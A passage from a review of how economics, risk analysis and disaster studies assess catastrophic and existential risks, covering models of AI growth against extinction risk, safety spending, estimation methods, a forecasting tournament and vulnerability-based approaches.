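When people face both threats, they would pay up to 40% of their consumption to remove one, so each project, which costs 35%, passes a cost-benefit test. Yet preventing both is worse than preventing one. The second catastrophe would make people poorer, and poorer people gain more from anything they can save from the first. Once one threat is removed, this extra value disappears, and people would give up only 33% of their remaining consumption to prevent the other, which is less than it costs.

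The ordinary cost-benefit rule still works for a small project such as a dam, because paying for it hardly changes what else people can afford. For larger dangers, preventing the worst one first and then reconsidering the rest can lead to the wrong choice. Martin and Pindyck give an example with three catastrophes. Preventing the first has a benefit far above its cost, while preventing either of the others has a benefit only somewhat above its cost. A society that could prevent only one should choose the first, but if it can prevent more than one, the best policy is to prevent the second and third and not the first.

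Martin and Pindyck applied the method to seven dangers: a deadly virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. Which of these are worth preventing depends in a complicated way on how patient and risk-averse people are, as Mapping Ignorance's *Which catastrophes should be averted?* explains. Martin and Pindyck found very little research on how likely these events are or what preventing them would cost, and they call their contribution largely theoretical.

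Their result supports Bostrom and Cirkovic's argument that researchers should compare global dangers with one another. But the catastrophes in their model are not existential, because each one destroys only a fraction of consumption and leaves survivors, and the same kind of catastrophe can happen again. Losing all consumption would make welfare infinitely negative, a problem Weitzman had already encountered. To include extinction, economists therefore need to assign a separate value to being alive.

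### Faster growth against a chance of extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones supplied one by giving death a welfare of zero and basing the value of life on what Americans pay for safety. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines that advanced AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, but that each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. He asks how long people should use it. The answer is until

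v = g/p

where g is the growth rate, p is the yearly risk of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is now roughly 6. Since g/p is 10, people should go on using AI until they are rich enough for v to reach 10.

How long that takes depends on η. If η is 1, v rises with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, for v to reach 10. This takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction in that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. If η is 2, v equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's, so v reaches 10 when c is 1.57. People should then stop after 4.5 years, with a 4% chance of extinction in that time. If η is 3, they should stop after 2.4 years, with a 2% chance.

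These results are also very sensitive to p, the yearly risk. If p is 2%, g/p is 5, v is already too high, and people should not use AI at all. Jones says he made up both risk figures to show how the trade-off works.

In a second model, people decide once whether to adopt AI, which kills them immediately or not at all. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting. The last column assumes that AI immediately makes consumption infinite. "Longer lives" means that AI also halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

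| η | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When η is above 1, consumption can raise welfare only up to a ceiling. With η at 2 or 3, people in rich countries are so close to that ceiling that even infinite wealth would justify only a small risk of extinction. Longer lives therefore matter far more to them than greater wealth. Jones (2025) said in a later talk that they need more years to enjoy what they have more than they need a fourth flat-screen television. In these models, only the total risk of dying matters, whether the cause is cancer or AI.

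This reasoning treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Under Parfit's argument, the two are very different. Jones acknowledges that many people do not consider them equivalent, and that their view could justify more caution.

Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction in Jones's model. With η at 2 and infinite consumption, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not change death rates. If AI halves them, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. Jones assumes a constant birth rate, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. He shows that this assumption is not essential. Even with a fixed number of births, doubling life expectancy doubles the population, and a utilitarian who did not discount the future would accept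 a 50% risk of extinction to achieve that.

That conclusion depends on the choice being final, because people who turn down AI in this model never get longer lives by a slower or safer route. Jones points out that it may be best to wait until researchers have made AI safer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends the model to allow a pause, and its corrected results favour pausing under some assumptions.

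### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that people will develop AI anyway and asks how much they should pay to make it safer. He had first thought the question "too open-ended to be usefully addressed by standard economics", but Covid-19 gave him a benchmark. Americans gave up nearly 4% of national income, mostly by limiting their own activity, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

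American agencies value the prevention of one death at about $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's income per head. Spread over twenty years, that is at least 5% of national income a year. This would be the right amount only if the money removed the whole risk, so Jones added assumptions about how much risk spending would remove. In his main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years. Half of that risk cannot be removed, and spending a full year's national income would remove half of the rest.

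On these assumptions, people should spend 15.8% of national income on safety every year for a decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. They should spend 8.3% if the initial risk is only 0.5%, and 29.5% if they also care about one future generation as large as the present one. Under some conditions they should spend nothing. In approximate form, spending is worthwhile only if

ξ × T × W > 1

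where ξ is the share of the removable risk that one year's national income would eliminate, T is the number of years available, and W is what removing that risk is worth, in years of income. In the main case, this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, W would be a tenth as large and the product would be 0.3, so even the first dollar would be wasted.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of national income. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%.

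The value of life in this calculation is a standard official figure, but there is no comparable evidence for ξ. Jones treated every value from 0 to 0.99 as equally likely, so his average depends on the assumption that money spent on AI safety has a good chance of working. He also used an American value of life, and people in poorer countries could not afford to pay nearly as much.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, report an even greater willingness to pay. In one scenario, the risk of extinction grows over time but still seems almost negligible. An ideal planner would still give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid it, especially if growth is fast and the planner is patient.

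### Counting only people alive today

Jones's main case gives no weight to future generations. In their chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley similarly argued that standard cost-benefit analysis can justify large government spending on reducing existential risk without any appeal to longtermism.

The United States has about 340 million people. Suppose a programme would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills all of them by one in a thousand. It would save 340,000 American lives in expectation, worth $3.4 trillion at $10 million each. A government that applied the same test to this programme as to road safety should approve it at any lower price. If the programme lowered the chance by only one in a million, the limit would be $3.4 billion.

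The calculation leaves out foreigners and people not yet born. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, an earlier forum post, applied similar reasoning to the whole world, where extinction would have caused 7.6 billion premature deaths.

This approach avoids most of the philosophical disputes about extinction. A voter can accept it while believing that nobody loses anything by never being born. But it still requires an estimate of how much the programme lowers the risk, which is no easier to make than it was for Greaves and MacAskill. Under this approach, the government should fund the cheapest measures first and stop when the next would cost more than $10 million per American life saved. A longtermist who counted Sagan's 500 trillion future people would want spending to continue far beyond that point.

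### Why growth might first raise and then lower the danger

In Jones's first paper, people who refuse to use AI are safe from extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that stopping development is not safe if dangerous technologies already exist, because the same risk would remain every year, and any constant risk makes a catastrophe certain in the end. Returning to the technology of 1924 would not help for long either, because people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and biological hazards of the past century again. If they did so often enough, one of those dangers would destroy them.

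Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner therefore ask whether growth could make the world safer. In their main model, technology, A, sets the most that people could consume. People choose to consume a fraction x of this amount and give up the rest for safety. The yearly risk of catastrophe is proportional to

A^α × x^β

In the paper's illustration, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume as much as they can, the risk doubles. If they keep consumption at its old level and put all the new capacity into safety, x falls by half and the risk is multiplied by 2 × ¼, which halves it.

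Poor people gain a lot from extra consumption, so at first they accept each new technology and the danger grows. Once they are rich enough to value safety more than extra consumption, they start to forgo some consumption, and the danger declines. Economists call this kind of rise and fall a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who suggested that inequality follows one as countries develop.

Humanity can survive indefinitely in this model only if η is above 1. On the best path, the benefit of consuming 1% more equals the harm from the extra risk. When η is above 1, that benefit shrinks towards zero as people get richer, while the value of survival approaches a fixed ceiling. People therefore accept less and less risk, and it falls fast enough to leave some chance that the catastrophe never happens. When η is below 1, the benefit of consuming more grows as fast as the value of survival, so the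 risk settles at a constant level and catastrophe is inevitable. When η is exactly 1, the risk keeps falling, but too slowly to prevent eventual catastrophe.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration starts in 1949 and sets η at 1.5. It uses the Stern Review's figure of 0.1% a year for today's risk, which begins to fall around 2050. In this simulation, humanity has about a 65% chance of avoiding catastrophe forever. A sudden ten-year advance in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because people would skip ten dangerous years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the numbers partly to put the turning point near 2050, so the simulation is not evidence that the risk will peak then.

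Thorstad had criticised Aschenbrenner's 2020 version for treating consumption as the source of danger. In the 2024 version, the danger comes from technology, and people give up some consumption to control it. The model still requires β to be larger than α, because otherwise people could not reduce the risk without eventually giving up all their consumption.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's conclusion also requires governments to choose well. They acknowledge that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse it, and they cite Shulman and Thornley's view that present policy is far from ideal. One commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of a 2019 draft, gave a reason to expect such a failure: countries that fear conquest may spend money on dangerous weapons no matter how rich they are. This objection is strong because the model has a single planner who acts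 for everybody and so has no rivals to fear.

The case for faster growth is weaker if the danger comes from introducing a technology, as in Jones's model of AI, rather than from living with it. If each invention carries a one-time risk, introducing the same inventions faster does not change the chance of surviving them all, and it lowers that chance if inventions are more dangerous when several arrive together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the effect of faster growth ambiguous in such cases. In a December 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that the growth rate with the least total risk is usually above zero and may be high.

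*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) also considers the idea that richer societies will pay more for safety, but concludes from it that, other things being equal, safety deserves more consideration than faster growth.

### Population ethics in economic models

Most of these models leave aside whether a larger population is better. *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change* (Méjean, Pottier and colleagues, 2020) made the question explicit. It compared climate policies that change the probability of early extinction, using a range of utilitarian standards that differ in how much they value additional people. Extinction risk influenced the choice of policy more than the ordinary economic damage from warming did.

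A preference for large populations usually favoured the most ambitious climate policy. Low aversion to inequality between generations usually did too, but sometimes had the opposite effect. Stronger aversion to inequality reduces both the welfare lost when the present generation consumes less and the welfare gained by preventing extinction, and either reduction can be larger. The ethical case for a climate policy therefore depends on how much richer future people will be, as well as on how much we care about them.

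In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) granted that present and future people matter equally but questioned what longtermists usually infer from this. They argued that the case for putting extinction first assumes the population would at least partly recover after a lesser catastrophe. Without any recovery, a smaller disaster would also have permanent effects.

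If birth and death rates do not depend on population size, a catastrophe that kills 1% of the population, or 80 million people, makes every later generation 1% smaller. Preventing that catastrophe for certain then adds as many future people as lowering the probability of extinction by one percentage point. The same assumption reverses Parfit's comparison, because a war that killed 99% of people would also remove 99% of everyone who would have lived later, and going from there to extinction would be the smaller loss.

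If the survivors instead multiply until they reach a limit set by land or other resources, Parfit's conclusion holds again. But permanently raising this limit would also benefit every later generation. Alexandrie and Eden conclude that, in standard population models, some other ways of producing lasting benefits are at least as cost-effective as preventing extinction.

The disagreement is partly about facts, and the historical evidence on them is unclear. World population kept growing after the 1918 influenza, but this does not show that it returned to the size it would have reached without the pandemic.

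### A respectable subject without a subfield

Economists can now publish on extinction in prominent places, but the literature is still only a few papers by well-known economists and people close to one Oxford institute. Martin and Pindyck's article appeared in the *American Economic Review*, one of the discipline's leading journals. Jones's paper on the AI gamble appeared in its sister journal, *American Economic Review: Insights*, in December 2024. The University of Chicago Press published the paper on spending in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a conference volume from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). Jones also presented that paper at the NBER's meeting on economic growth in July 2025.

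These outlets have no stake in the success of existential-risk studies. Jones draws on the field more openly than Nordhaus or Weitzman did, citing Bostrom, Ord and MacAskill and thanking Ord for comments on the paper about spending. But he relies mainly on the value of life that American agencies already use, and his argument does not depend on the field's claims about lost potential.

EconPapers, a catalogue of economics research, lists only two citations of Jones's chapter on spending, though the chapter is recent. The works that cite Jones's earlier article include papers on the data economy and on companies' use of AI to set prices, so some of its readers are evidently more interested in the economics of AI than in extinction.

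Other contributions had closer ties to the field and its donors. Méjean and colleagues published in an interdisciplinary climate journal. Trammell and Aschenbrenner received support from Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism. The Global Priorities Institute issued the first version of Alexandrie and Eden's paper. It also issued Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, in a series that included papers by Maya Eden on discounting and Susana Campos-Martins on measuring AI risk from share prices. The institute's predoctoral programme gave young researchers a route into economics departments until it closed.

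## Risk analysis and the problem of estimating unprecedented events

Economists need a probability of extinction to calculate what preventing it is worth. Jones made up the 1% annual probability in his model of AI, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner borrowed their figure from the Stern Review. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, specialists with their own standards, journals and professional society estimate the chance of disaster.

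### What risk analysts do

ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, divides the work into stages. Analysts identify what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how harmful it would be, and evaluate whether the risk is acceptable. Managers then decide how to treat unacceptable risks. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, review techniques for the first three stages. A bow tie diagram, for example, links an accident to its possible causes on one side and its consequences on the other, and marks the safeguards that should interrupt each path. Koessler and Schuett recommend such methods to companies trying to build human-level AI, but warn that the methods are not sufficient for catastrophic risks.

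Unprecedented events cause the most trouble at the second stage. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails by counting failures, because valves fail often. Analysts can't estimate the probability that civilization will end this way, because it has never happened and they wouldn't survive to record it if it did.

Even when an event can recur, a short record can be misleading. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods*, imagine asteroids of a certain size that have a 0.4% chance of hitting the Earth each year. A century of records would have a 67% chance of containing no impact, and an analyst who relied on those records alone would underestimate the danger. Counting near misses would improve the estimate. People can never find a past event that would have killed everyone in their own record, because they would not exist if it had happened. Milan Ćirković, Anders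 Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this gap the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 article in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

Without frequencies to count, analysts can treat a probability as a degree of belief and revise it as evidence arrives. People who start with different beliefs usually end up close together if evidence is plentiful, but when it is scarce, their estimates depend largely on the beliefs they started with.

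*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of rough numbers by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either. Risk managers often have to make decisions using imprecise and disputed probabilities. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands certainty before acting, but the engineers had seen damage on earlier flights to the type of seal that failed, and nobody has comparable evidence about human extinction.

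### Early articles in *Risk Analysis*

*Risk Analysis*, published by the Society for Risk Analysis, took up the subject a year before Bostrom and Cirkovic's volume appeared. In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, the health economist Jason Matheny (2007) estimated the cost-effectiveness of preventing asteroid impacts large enough to cause extinction, relying on the familiar expected-value argument about future lives. He also wondered why cost-effectiveness analysts had neglected the subject. He suggested that they might have thought extinction was impossible, inevitable or beyond anyone's control, or that the problems of method and philosophy might have seemed impossible to overcome.

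Asteroids are a convenient example because astronomers can count them. In *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks*, Tonn and Stiefel (2013) considered extinction from any cause. They objected that none of the high estimates in circulation came from a rigorous method, and compared several methods that researchers could use instead.

One of these methods, evidential reasoning, allows people to leave part of their belief uncommitted. Someone might decide that humanity's adaptability gives 30% support to its surviving the next thousand years and 10% to its dying out, leaving 60% uncommitted. A single probability would hide how inconclusive the evidence is. Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel recommended combining the methods and showing all the results to a panel of experts before asking for an overall judgement.

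### When the safety argument may be wrong

Careful calculations raise a further problem. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, which the *Journal of Risk Research* published in 2010, considered scientists who put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, this is the chance of catastrophe if the scientists' argument is sound. The overall probability is

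P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

where X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound, and ¬A means that it is flawed. Suppose that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The probability is just over one in a million, a thousand times the scientists' figure of one in a billion. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so it would still be about one in a million if the scientists had calculated one in a trillion.

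Researchers have some evidence about how often arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model suggesting that biomedical journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Researchers have much less evidence about P(X|¬A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, which Ord and colleagues acknowledge is the hardest part of the formula to estimate. A flawed argument for an experiment's safety does not make the experiment dangerous. If the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand, the second term outweighs the first only if P(X|¬A) is above about one in a million.

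"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible flaws in a risk assessment into errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody then knew that radioactive decay heats it. In 1954 American weapons designers understood the relevant physics but left one reaction out of their model, and their bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted.

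Particle colliders were the main test case. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, physicists calculated that its chance of destroying the Earth by producing strangelets was below two in a billion per year. They reasoned that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe without visible disaster. The calculation took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far higher than the risk the physicists were estimating.

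In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in its safety case. Observers will always find that their own planet has survived, however dangerous such collisions are, so Earth's survival does not show that the collisions are safe. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion a year, so the flaw had made no practical difference, but nobody knew that when the collider started.

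Ord and colleagues then examined the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, where critics feared that collisions might create a black hole. Since destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people, accepting no more than 1,000 expected deaths would require the chance of disaster given a flawed safety argument, multiplied by the chance of a flaw (P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)), to be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the argument had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought nobody had justified such a low figure and called for further analysis. They also praised the physicists for offering three separate lines of argument, since a later one could still hold if an earlier one failed.

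*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies similar reasoning to courts. One of the physicists behind the safety analysis had spoken of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. A judge could ignore a risk that small if the figure were trustworthy.

One objection is that applying the formula would rule out every action, because nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil is harmless. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism for disaster, holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to cause one. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should accept the original estimate of one in a billion, the combined estimate is about one in ten million, a hundred times the original.

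### How to grade an estimate

By 2020 there were enough published estimates for a survey. In a paper in *Futures*, Beard and colleagues collected 67 claims about 13 kinds of hazard and graded ten methods.

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use for small teams | Usefulness for policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday argument and similar reasoning | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
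| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees, which map how failures combine | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks, which also show how causes depend on one another | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's judgement | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
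| Giving some experts' answers more weight | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured questioning and discussion | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The grades are informal judgements, but some estimates disagreed so widely that the problem was clear without precise grading. Two groups of researchers used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory work on influenza, and their answers differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. All the sources on AI relied at least partly on subjective opinion.

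Beard and colleagues also criticised existential-risk researchers for repeating poor estimates when better ones were available. They recommended more structured discussion, such as the Delphi technique, which the American research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s. In this technique, experts answer questions separately, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of their answers and reasons, and the experts then revise their answers.

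Getting specialists to take part can be difficult. When David Manheim asked experts on infectious disease how likely a natural disease was to kill a billion people, they disputed that it could happen. He challenged them to give a fundamental reason why it was impossible and asked what properties such a disease would need. They then reached reasonable agreement, and only one still called the event impossible. None would be quoted, because they thought even discussing such an event could damage their reputations. This is direct evidence of a professional barrier to the subject, though it comes from one small, unpublished exercise.

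Seth Baum welcomed the survey in a published reply but thought it neglected severity. He separated the probability of an initial disaster from the probability that the disaster would cause civilization to collapse or worse. If nuclear war had a 10% chance of happening and such a war had a 2% chance of ending civilization, the combined probability would be 0.2%. Near misses and equipment failures are useful evidence for the first probability. The second depends on how well survivors would cope, which disaster researchers study as vulnerability.

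Baum also found that easier methods tended to give worse results, so better estimates would generally take more work. He argued that decision-makers only sometimes need a probability, because a cheap measure that reduces several dangers may be worth taking whatever the exact figures are.

In *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) agreed with most of this. They accepted a trade-off between rigour and ease of use but maintained that researchers could easily improve on both, which implies that much existing work was worse than it needed to be, given the resources available. They also raised concerns that terms such as "existential catastrophe" can carry value judgements, and argued that the right kind of probability claim depends on its context. They had earlier rejected Tonn and Stiefel's proposal to give one panel the results of every method, because it could introduce bias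 and erase useful differences between approaches. The exchange did not settle what analysts should estimate or how much effort a better estimate is worth.

### The forecasting tournament

Two years later, the Forecasting Research Institute tried structured discussion on a large scale. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together 89 specialists and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants made forecasts alone, discussed them within their own group, and then worked in mixed teams. Nobody can reward a correct forecast of extinction, so the organisers offered money for persuasive explanations and for predicting other participants' answers.

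The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist saw a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster put the chances at 9% and 1%. The tournament counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed at least 10% of humanity within five years.

The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Commenters on the announcement compared the superforecasters' answers with Ord's estimates in *The Precipice*.

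| Danger | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Ord: existential catastrophe within a century |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 0.38% | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.1% |

Ord's category is wider than extinction, so his numbers should be somewhat higher. But the wider category cannot easily explain why he thought engineered pandemics were about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as dangerous as engineered pandemics.

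Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly changed participants' minds. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less surprising if participants were looking to confirm what they already believed, especially on questions that would be answered too late for a wrong forecast to embarrass anyone. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other participants were.

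The format may also have contributed. Several participants recalled slow written exchanges with mostly anonymous teammates, and about half of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the specialists' higher estimates are weak evidence of what biologists or nuclear experts in general believe.

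The wording of such questions can greatly affect the answers. In a related survey, members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. One of the institute's employees expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the subject, but nobody had tested this during the tournament.

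By mid-2025, the organisers could score 38 of the 172 questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups clearly beat educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules: assuming no change and continuing the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy considerably.

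Both groups underestimated progress in AI. On four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and specialists 8.6%. The specialists were less wrong about the speed of AI progress, which is relevant to the largest disagreement in the tournament but does not settle how dangerous such systems are.

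The organisers had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term forecasts to trust. So far they cannot, because accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about existential risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* treats the tournament's forecasts as the "gold standard" for future biological catastrophes. They may be the best available, but the scoring gives no reason to prefer one group's estimates of extinction risk to the other's.

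### The tragedy of the uncommons

Better estimates will not help if governments ignore them. Jonathan Wiener, a Duke University law professor and former president of the Society for Risk Analysis, explained why they might in "The Tragedy of the Uncommons" (*Global Policy*, 2016). In the tragedy of the commons, fishermen can see that the fish are disappearing, but each gains by catching more. Societies sometimes solve such problems after experiencing the damage. Wiener argued that people neglect rare catastrophes for different reasons.

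People judge danger partly by how easily they can recall an example, and nobody can recall an event that has never happened. They also become numb to large numbers, so a billion deaths do not seem a thousand times as bad as a million. Courts deter carelessness by threatening punishment or damages, but this cannot work if the disaster would destroy both the court and the culprit.

Wiener argued that the best reason to take precautions against such events is that people cannot learn from them afterwards, not that their probabilities are uncertain. This argument does not depend on the value of future generations. Like Bostrom and Cirkovic, he warned that a precaution against one catastrophe may cause another, already a standard concern in risk analysis.

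Baum's Global Catastrophic Risk Institute has organised sessions at the Society for Risk Analysis's annual meetings, and *Risk Analysis* has continued to publish on the subject. Much of the work still came from existential-risk researchers. The main exchange about methods appeared in *Futures*, and the 2025 article on the tournament appeared in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. These are respectable outlets that existential-risk researchers do not control, but the articles do not show that many professional risk analysts have changed what they study.

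### An official assessment

In a 2023 article in *Risk Analysis*, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson argued that governments should include global catastrophic and existential risks in their national risk assessments. They wanted governments to look further ahead and consult more openly. In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 had already required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of these risks.

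In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, RAND researchers Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) examined AI, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. They estimated each risk's likelihood and consequences where they could, described its causes and uncertainties, and considered whether it would change over the next decade and how it could be reduced. This is close to the ordinary sequence of identifying, estimating, evaluating and treating a risk, and governments plan over a decade much more often than over the century that Ord considered.

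Congress used the field's vocabulary but changed its meaning. As Pielke (2024) notes in *Global Existential Risks*, the Act defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome "that would result in human extinction". A permanent dictatorship would not count, so officials can apply the definition without deciding what humanity's potential is. The Act's definition of global catastrophic risk covers events that would significantly harm or set back civilization worldwide and sets no minimum death toll.

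The Act also listed examples of the dangers it covered, including pandemics, nuclear war and emerging technologies, but Sundaram and Mani find its criteria for choosing them unclear. Legislators had therefore done much of the work of identifying risks, normally the analysts' first task, before RAND began.

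## Disaster studies: hazard, exposure and vulnerability at global scale

RAND's assessment and Ord's table of probabilities both covered each danger separately. Many disaster researchers would object to starting there. They study why earthquakes, floods and epidemics kill far more people in some places than in others, and they attribute most of the difference to poverty, building standards and government.

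### Why disasters are not natural

Disaster researchers divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The hazard is the damaging event or process, such as an earthquake. Exposure means the people, buildings and farms in its way, and vulnerability means the conditions that make them susceptible to harm. For much of the twentieth century, researchers concentrated on the hazard. According to *The dialectics of disaster*, an opposing view formed in the 1980s around the book *Interpretations of Calamity*, whose contributors argued that disasters reveal the structure of ordinary life. One of them, Michael Watts, had studied a drought in northern Nigeria that ruined poorer households, while rich ones came through it because they owned large herds and other assets. The drought was at most "a catalyst" for losses that came from how property was distributed.

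In Engelsberg Ideas' *When disaster strikes*, Ilan Kelman, professor of disasters and health at University College London, compares two similar earthquakes from December 2003. The one in central California killed two people, and the one in southern Iran killed about 25,000. In Bangladesh, a cyclone in 1970 killed perhaps half a million people, but storms in 2020 and 2021 killed only dozens, because the country had greatly improved its preparations, evacuation and shelters. Kelman concludes that "describing a disaster must focus on society, not nature". The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) campaigns against the phrase "natural disaster" for the same reason.

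Kelman also applies this reasoning to global events. In *COVID‐19*, Kelman (2020) called vulnerability "the causative factor" in the pandemic. Doctors in Wuhan quickly recognised a new disease, but the authorities silenced them. Many wealthier governments already had plans that called for stronger health systems, yet their systems failed.

From this standpoint, a list of events that might cause extinction mistakes the trigger for the cause. An entry like "volcanoes, 1 in 10,000" combines the chance of an eruption with an unstated assumption about how well people would cope. Kelman also distrusts thresholds. One of the most widely used disaster databases includes only events that kill at least ten people or meet one of three other conditions, so it might omit lightning that kills nine people in a village of 90. He adds that frequent small disasters can together do more harm than the large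 ones that meet the threshold. A threshold of deaths among 10% of humanity would exclude almost everything his discipline studies.

### Boring apocalypses

The fullest attempt to bring this approach into existential-risk studies came from three legal scholars. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a paper first published in 2018, wrote the risk as a product:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

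"Governing Boring Apocalypses" treats existential risk as the product of hazard, vulnerability and exposure. It defines the hazard as "what kills us", vulnerability as "how we die", and exposure as the point where the two meet. The formula is not meant for calculation, since none of the terms has a unit, but it shows three places to intervene. Halving vulnerability reduces the product as much as halving the hazard does, which matters for hazards such as volcanic eruptions that nobody knows how to make less frequent.

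Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas accept that some hazards, which they call existential hazards, could end humanity by themselves, and they think the field has identified these well. They mainly argue that an existential outcome does not require an existential hazard. A modest shock, or a series of shocks too small to notice, could cause one if the systems people depend on were fragile enough. The result would be a "boring apocalypse", a slow and tangled collapse with no spectacular cause.

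Liu and colleagues support this with studies of past civilizations, some of which fell after small disturbances. This evidence is suggestive at best, because those collapses were regional and people elsewhere carried on. They reply that formerly separate civilizations have now merged into one, so a collapse could spread everywhere. That makes a global collapse conceivable, but it doesn't show how likely one is or whether it would be permanent.

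They then sort vulnerabilities by origin, using categories that partly follow the legal distinction between omission, negligence and intention. The table applies these categories to the world's food supply after a large volcanic eruption.

| Type of vulnerability | Origin | Example |
|---|---|---|
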